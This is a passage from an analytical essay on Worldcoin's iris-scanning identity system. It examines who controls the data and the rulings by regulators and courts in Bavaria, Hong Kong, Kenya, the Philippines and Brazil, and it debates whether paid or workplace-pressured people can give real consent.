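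Even perfect cryptography would not fully resolve Snowden's objection. The system exists to check whether each newcomer's eye has been scanned before. Splitting the iris codes among several parties makes them far harder to steal, but it doesn't stop whoever controls those parties, or a state that can compel them, from checking whether a particular eye has been scanned.

### Who controls the system

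Worldcoin presented itself as an alternative to centralised services, and parts of it are decentralised. The list of verified keys is on a public blockchain, a website can check a proof without the company's permission, and much of the software is open for inspection. But the steps before a key reaches the list depend on a small group of organisations.

Tools for Humanity makes the Orb and the app. The foundation, which is in the Cayman Islands, took legal responsibility for the iris data at the launch and decides how its contractors process it. In 2024 those contractors were its subsidiary and Tools for Humanity, and BayLDA described close "corporate, economic and personal ties" among them. The foundation had signed contracts that penalised anyone who recombined the shares, but BayLDA gave the contracts little weight because the foundation could change its instructions or waive the penalty.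 Amazon had agreed only to its standard customer terms.

Control of the money is concentrated too. The supply of WLD is capped at 10 billion for the first 15 years, so the quarter reserved for insiders is 2.5 billion, enough to pay the 25 WLD joining grant to 100 million people. That is more than five times as many people as Orbs had verified by mid-2026. The objection in CoinDesk's column to insiders' original one-fifth share was that insiders who sold their tokens would lower the value of what users had received for their scans. This objection is more about fairness than privacy, because holding WLD gives nobody access to iris codes, but it does give the people running the project a financial reason to keep enrolment growing.

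Bryan Ford, the proof-of-personhood researcher who doubted that Worldcoin protected privacy, objected to its reliance on a central biometric database. Pseudonym parties don't need one because they don't need a record of who attended before, whereas a system that enrols people one at a time over years must keep some record of them. Worldcoin still needs the database even if it is split, although splitting it changes who can read it.

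Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave a more mixed verdict in an essay published on the day of the 2023 launch. He thought that Worldcoin's design protected privacy better than many people assumed, and that no method of proving personhood was ideal. His main worry about central control was that outsiders can't verify that an Orb's hardware contains no back door. A manufacturer could use one to create as many fake people as it liked, even if everything else were decentralised. He favoured developing several methods side by side.

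Buterin's concern is different from Snowden's, and splitting the iris codes doesn't address it. Split codes protect users from the operators, but a rigged Orb could create fake World IDs, which would deceive the websites and other users who rely on each ID belonging to a real person. Letting several independent manufacturers make Orbs would reduce the dependence on one company, but a single corrupt manufacturer could still add fake IDs.

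### The Bavarian decision

BayLDA began its investigation in April 2023 and coordinated its decision with the other European authorities concerned. It reprimanded the foundation for storing the iris codes in plain text, and ruled that the kind of firewalls and access controls an online shop uses were not enough for biometric data. It also ordered the foundation to erase the codes and shares collected through its European business between the launch and 13 December 2024, to get explicit consent for storing such data in future, and to let people delete it. The foundation would face a €50,000 penalty for each main order it failed to carry out, a small sum for a company once valued at $1 billion, but the authority reserved the right to impose fines as well.

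The foundation had argued that the shares were anonymous, so European data protection law did not apply to them. BayLDA rejected this because the foundation could have the shares recombined with little effort, and because it was already using them every day to tell one person from another. BayLDA acknowledged that involving an outside party acting on its own authority might change the first part of this analysis. The second reason would still apply, because the system has to tell people apart to be useful. BayLDA left the security of the split system for a separate examination.

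The order to allow deletion challenges a central part of the design. At first the app listed the iris code as something users could not delete. The foundation offered a way to "un-verify" from 2 April to 8 May 2024, then withdrew it when it introduced the shares, because it did not regard them as personal data. It told BayLDA that going further would risk defeating the purpose of World ID. The concern is reasonable, because somebody who votes in a poll, deletes their code and enrols again gets a new secret number and could vote in the same poll again undetected. The project could still limit people to one World ID at a time, but not to one in a lifetime. A waiting period before re-enrolment would not solve this, since enforcing it requires some record of the eye.

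The company had told BayLDA that a website could use World ID to ban a user permanently, even if that person opened a new account. This would help keep out fraudsters, but a mistaken ban would also be tied to the person's body, which is close to what Snowden meant by a ticket-punch. A right to deletion gives both fraudsters and people banned by mistake a way around the ban.

The company said at once that it would appeal, according to BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024). BeInCrypto reported that the company had appealed and considered the findings outdated because they concerned technology it had replaced. That objection is fair for the plain-text database but not for the orders about the shares, which were in use when BayLDA decided. An appeal delays the deadlines, which run only from the day the decision becomes final. No ruling on the appeal appears to have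 been published by late 2026, and BayLDA's report on its work in 2025, *15. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), does not list Worldcoin in its contents or index.

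## Whether paid or pressured people can consent

The Bavarian authority told the foundation to get people's explicit consent before storing data from their irises. Digital rights groups doubt that many of the people who queue for an Orb can give it. They argue that people did not understand what they were agreeing to, that money swayed people who needed it, and that people who refuse a scan may eventually lose access to work or services. News reports often treat these objections as one. A clear form in Kiswahili would address the first objection but not the influence of a $50 payment, and ending the payments would not help an employee whose manager expects a scan.

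### The digital rights groups' case

Elias Okwara, Africa policy manager at the digital rights group Access Now, told BuzzFeed News in 2022 that informed consent means being "in a position to fully understand what is going on". Most Kenyans speak Kiswahili and Worldcoin's forms were in English, so he thought it would be hard to explain to people what would happen to their data.

His colleague Agneris Sampieri read the privacy policy when the currency launched in Mexico in July 2023. She told Context that the policy did not specify where the company could store data or for how long, and that Mexicans might fall outside its legal protections because the company was based in Germany and the United States. She also warned of the risks when "users lose all control over the data generated through their biometrics". Mexico's data protection authority could not intervene because it was one commissioner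 short of the five it needed to operate.

Ten people in Mexico told Context that they weren't worried about their biometrics. None of them had read the privacy notice, so a translated version could not have informed them. Poverty and poor schooling don't explain this, since the group included a software developer and an IT consultant.

Adam Schwartz, a senior staff attorney at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told BuzzFeed News that paying people for their biometrics was "very problematic to privacy and to equity", regardless of whether Worldcoin was a currency company or a data broker. Worldcoin replied that it was not a data company and did not sell or exploit users' personal data.

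Okwara, Sampieri and Schwartz were answering reporters' questions, but EFF had already published its opposition to "data dividends", in which companies pay people for the use of their data, in 2020, before Worldcoin was publicly known. EFF gave two main reasons. The first was that the payments would be tiny. Facebook's revenue in 2019 averaged about $7 per user per quarter, so even handing over all of it would have given each user about $28 a year. The second was that the payments would tempt mainly people for whom a few dollars matter, which would divide society into privacy "haves" and "have-nots".

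The first reason applies poorly to Worldcoin, because its joining grant was worth about twice that yearly sum at launch, but the second applies well. EFF also took some comfort in how much personal information goes out of date, since companies then have to ask for more and people get another chance to refuse. People who have given Worldcoin an iris scan don't get that chance, because the iris doesn't go out of date in the same way.

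On the day Worldcoin launched, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023), an American research and advocacy group, issued a formal statement accusing the project of "bribing the poorest and most vulnerable people" to hand over biometrics they could never change. It urged regulators to investigate.

### What officials saw in Hong Kong

In April 2022, Worldcoin responded to the charge that people did not understand what they were agreeing to by promising translated forms and saying that operators explained the terms. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, sent staff to check both. Its *Privacy Commissioner’s Office Finds that the Operation of the Worldcoin Project* (2024) describes ten covert visits to six sites in December 2023 and January 2024, followed by searches under court warrants.

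Neither the privacy notice nor the biometric consent form was available in Chinese some 20 months after translations were promised. The operators did not explain the documents, check that people understood them, warn of any risks, answer questions or verify anyone's age. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, Ada Chung, concluded that participants could not make an informed choice or give "a real consent". Worldcoin had scanned 8,302 people in the city.

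These visits are better evidence than interviews with dissatisfied users, because the officials watched ordinary sign-ups at every site they investigated. The visits also took place long after the field tests, so the company could no longer blame problems on an early experiment. The company later supplied a Chinese privacy notice, but the PCPD had seen no evidence that it was adequate.

Chung also ruled that Worldcoin collected too much data. She objected to its keeping face and iris images for up to ten years just to train its software. She also considered the images unnecessary, partly because an operator standing beside the Orb could see that a visitor was human. This last argument is weak because an operator can't see whether the visitor has already enrolled at another site, which is what the iris scan is for. Kenyan operators also registered people repeatedly, which gives the company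 reason not to rely on an operator's word.

Her objection about errors is stronger. The consent form warned that the system might wrongly flag someone as already signed up, but Worldcoin gave people no way to report such a mistake.

Chung ordered the project to stop scanning in Hong Kong. In *Why Hongkongers should protect biometric data*, Liu reported Altman's response that the company operated within the law there and elsewhere.

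### The Kenyan judgment

The fullest court ruling on consent came from Kenya on 5 May 2025. Katiba Institute, which litigates on constitutional rights, had sued in August 2023 with the Law Society of Kenya and three other organisations. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court ruled on two main grounds against Tools for Humanity, the foundation, a related company that handled the tokens, and their local agent, Platinum De Plus.

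Kenyan law requires a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people and how to reduce them, before a company starts handling data in a high-risk way. Tools for Humanity said it submitted one in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023. The data commissioner had found the first version inadequate, citing an unclear legal basis and doubtful consent for sending data abroad. That version was also late, since Kenya's communications regulator dated the project's activities there from May 2021, more than a year earlier.

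On 23 June 2022 the commissioner told the company to restrict its processing for 60 days or until it gave a clear lawful basis. The company stopped Orb sign-ups in July, but on 14 September its lawyers wrote that it would go ahead, which Aburili called "utter defiance". By the dates in her own judgment, however, the 60 days had ended on 22 August, before the letter was sent. The company's conduct in 2023 looks worse. On 30 May the commissioner told it to stop collecting sensitive data immediately. The company disputed the legal reasoning in June and launched in Kenya anyway in July. The government suspended it on 2 August.

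The second ground was consent by inducement. People who accepted a scan received 25 WLD, then worth about 7,000 shillings, or $45 to $50. Bryan Mtembei, the recruiter in Nakuru, would have had to sign up 140 people to earn that much. Kenyan law defines consent as express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed. Aburili held that people might have felt they had to agree to get the tokens, and that the project had been "luring desperate and poor Kenyans".

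The companies told the court that taking part was voluntary and informed, and denied exchanging any government-issued currency for data. But people could sell the tokens, so the denial does little to show that they weren't paid. Platinum De Plus added that users could withdraw their consent and have their data deleted.

Aburili's reasoning about the money is fairly thin. She said that tokens "may" make people feel pressured, then found that they had not consented freely, without discussing testimony from anyone who had accepted a scan. The evidence about how agents worked is more persuasive. A team from several government agencies had found that some staff installed the app for users and accepted the terms on their behalf, so those users had not agreed to the terms, whether or not anyone paid them. The data commissioner also pointed out that the consent form asked users to agree at once to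 several things, including checking for duplicates, training AI on iris images and training personnel. The form gave them no way to accept the first and refuse the rest.

The High Court of Kenya prohibited Worldcoin from collecting biometric data without an adequate assessment, and also from collecting it with consent induced by WLD tokens. A better assessment would therefore not permit the project to keep paying people for scans. The court did not ban the Orb outright, so the project could apparently return if it completed a proper assessment, obtained the required registrations and approvals, and stopped offering tokens in exchange for consent.

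Aburili gave the companies seven days to erase the biometric data they had collected in Kenya with the Orb, under the commissioner's supervision. Katiba Institute later welcomed the deletion of all the unlawfully collected data and praised the commissioner for ensuring full compliance. Its director, Nora Mbagathi, said that people, especially in Africa, count as "an extractable data source", which is similar to Pete Howson's complaint about crypto-colonialism. Neither the judgment nor the institute's announcement mentions the split iris codes, which the foundation had told the Bavarian authority were not personal data.

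Some proceedings ended in the company's favor. Kenyan police closed a criminal inquiry into the project in 2024 without charges. This is consistent with the later judgment, since conduct can breach data protection law without being a crime that prosecutors could prove. In Chile, an attempt to revive a lawsuit against the project failed on appeal, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin adds privacy protection and age restriction, criticized in LatAm*.

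### The Philippine and Brazilian rulings on payment

The Philippines' National Privacy Commission objected to payment more directly. It began investigating Tools for Humanity in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Privacy Commission issued cease and desist order against Tools for Humanity*. That October it announced an order to stop all processing, which BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH* dates to 23 September. Ronda (2025), in *NPC halts TFH biometrics collection*, reported that people received between 2,000 pesos (about $36) and $100 worth of WLD per scan, and that the company had 31 Orb sites in the country.

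Biometric Update's *Philippines privacy authority orders halt to World biometrics processing* reports that the Philippine privacy commission found the payments were an "undue influence" on people's consent. The commission also found the privacy notice unclear and the collection of biometrics unnecessary for proving that someone is human. Its deputy commissioner, Jose Amelito Belarmino II, said that consent compromised by "the lure of compensation" was no longer a genuine choice.

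Tools for Humanity said it would ask the commission to reconsider. In the Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025), the company complained that the order came after a year of compliance work and would deny millions of Filipinos protection from scams and identity theft. Ryuji Wolf, a local operator who spoke for World, added, "We don't store, sell, or purchase biometric data."

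The claim about purchasing depends partly on how the exchange is described. The company can say that it gives people WLD for joining a network and scans them only to stop them from joining twice. That description fits the project today better than it fits the field tests, when the company needed the images to train its software. But people deciding whether to accept a scan face the same choice under either description, because they can't get the grant without one.

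Brazil's data protection authority objected to the payments because they "may interfere with the free expression of the will of individuals". It thought this especially likely when a person's vulnerability gives the payment more weight. In *Paying for Iris Scans*, an EPIC analysis that quotes the authority, Sherman (2025) argues that the rich can afford to refuse data collection while the poor cannot. He cites a worker at a Nairobi bus terminal who told the news site Rest of World in 2023, "The money will help me. Right now life isn't easy."

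### Whether money spoils consent

If Belarmino's remark were literally true, no one could validly consent to anything for money. That is hard to accept, because most people would not do their jobs unpaid, yet few would say that their wages make the decision to work any less their own. An offer of WLD adds an option, and a person who turns it down is no worse off than before. Katiba Institute and its allies argued in the Kenyan case that missing out on the tokens was itself a "detriment", but by that standard anyone who turns down an offer is harmed.

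The Brazilian authority's version is more careful because it ties the problem to need. But if poverty makes paid consent invalid, a software developer in Mexico City may take the tokens and the bus terminal worker, who needs them more, may not. Banning payment for everyone avoids the insult of singling out poor people, but it still denies money to people who wanted it. EFF would presumably accept that loss, because it objects less that each seller chooses badly than that a market in privacy leaves poor people as a group with less of it.

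A narrower argument, that payment makes poor information more dangerous, avoids both difficulties. People receive the grant at once, while the risks of a stored iris code are distant and hard to picture, so those who need the money have little reason to stop and ask questions. If operators also explain nothing, as in Hong Kong, the offer works partly by discouraging people from finding out what they are giving up. This argument does not depend on showing that poor people cannot choose for themselves. If it is right, better explanations would reduce the problem, though probably not remove it.

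Sign-up figures from a country where payments stopped would show how much the money matters. A collapse in enrolment would weaken any claim that people were joining because they wanted a World ID. It would not settle whether they had consented, because someone can do a thing only for the money and still choose it freely.

The company's other reply is that people can change their minds. The British regulator, ICO (2023), said at the launch that people must be able to withdraw consent "without detriment". This test is harder for the project to meet than a right to refuse, since a person who leaves presumably gives up the weekly WLD as well as the credential. The Block's *Worldcoin iris codes can be deleted upon request* reported in April 2024 that people could delete their iris codes, but this option lasted only about five weeks. People who enrolled in that period because of the promise had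 a much weaker right to withdraw than it had suggested.

### Orbs in the office

The criticism that people may lose work or services if they refuse is mostly about the future. On 18 October 2026, World made its identity check for Zoom calls generally available to Zoom's business customers and offered them an Orb in the office. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) points out that some of the first partner firms or their cryptocurrency arms had also bought WLD, so preventing fraud is not their only interest.

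The check compares the face image from the Orb, which is stored on the user's phone, with a live selfie and frames from the video call. If they match, everyone on the call sees a "Human" badge on that person's video. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. World justifies the product by citing a 2024 incident in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a call where every other participant was a deepfake.

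Employers can choose whether to use the service, but an employee's choice depends on the employer. World's sales material promises an Orb in the office "so that any employee can verify their World ID", which describes an offer rather than a requirement. Torpey's article includes the prediction "On a long enough timeline, you will be forced to orb", but he reports no case of a firm compelling anyone to accept a scan.

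Employees could feel pressure to enroll even if no rule required it. Suppose ten people join a call to approve a large payment, and nine have the badge. The tenth may have a principled objection to iris scans, but the others now see that person as the most likely deepfake. Refusing has little consequence when few colleagues have enrolled, but the last holdout may have to explain themselves at every meeting. A worker is also less free to refuse a manager's request than a passer-by in a shopping mall is to refuse an offer of tokens.

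The company usually replies that people can use its products without a scan. This is somewhat persuasive outside Zoom, since the company left the app running in Kenya when it paused Orb sign-ups, and businesses can now choose to accept proof other than a scan. It is less persuasive for Zoom, where the three-way comparison starts from the Orb's picture. But an employer already knows its staff, so it could photograph them in person and compare those photographs with the video feed. This would catch many of the same impostors without scanning anyone's irises.

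An employer that made the scan compulsory would struggle in some countries to claim that its employees had consented. Under the Kenyan regulations at issue in the 2025 case, consent is not free when it is a non-negotiable term, so an employer there would need another legal basis for the scan even if employees had signed a consent form.
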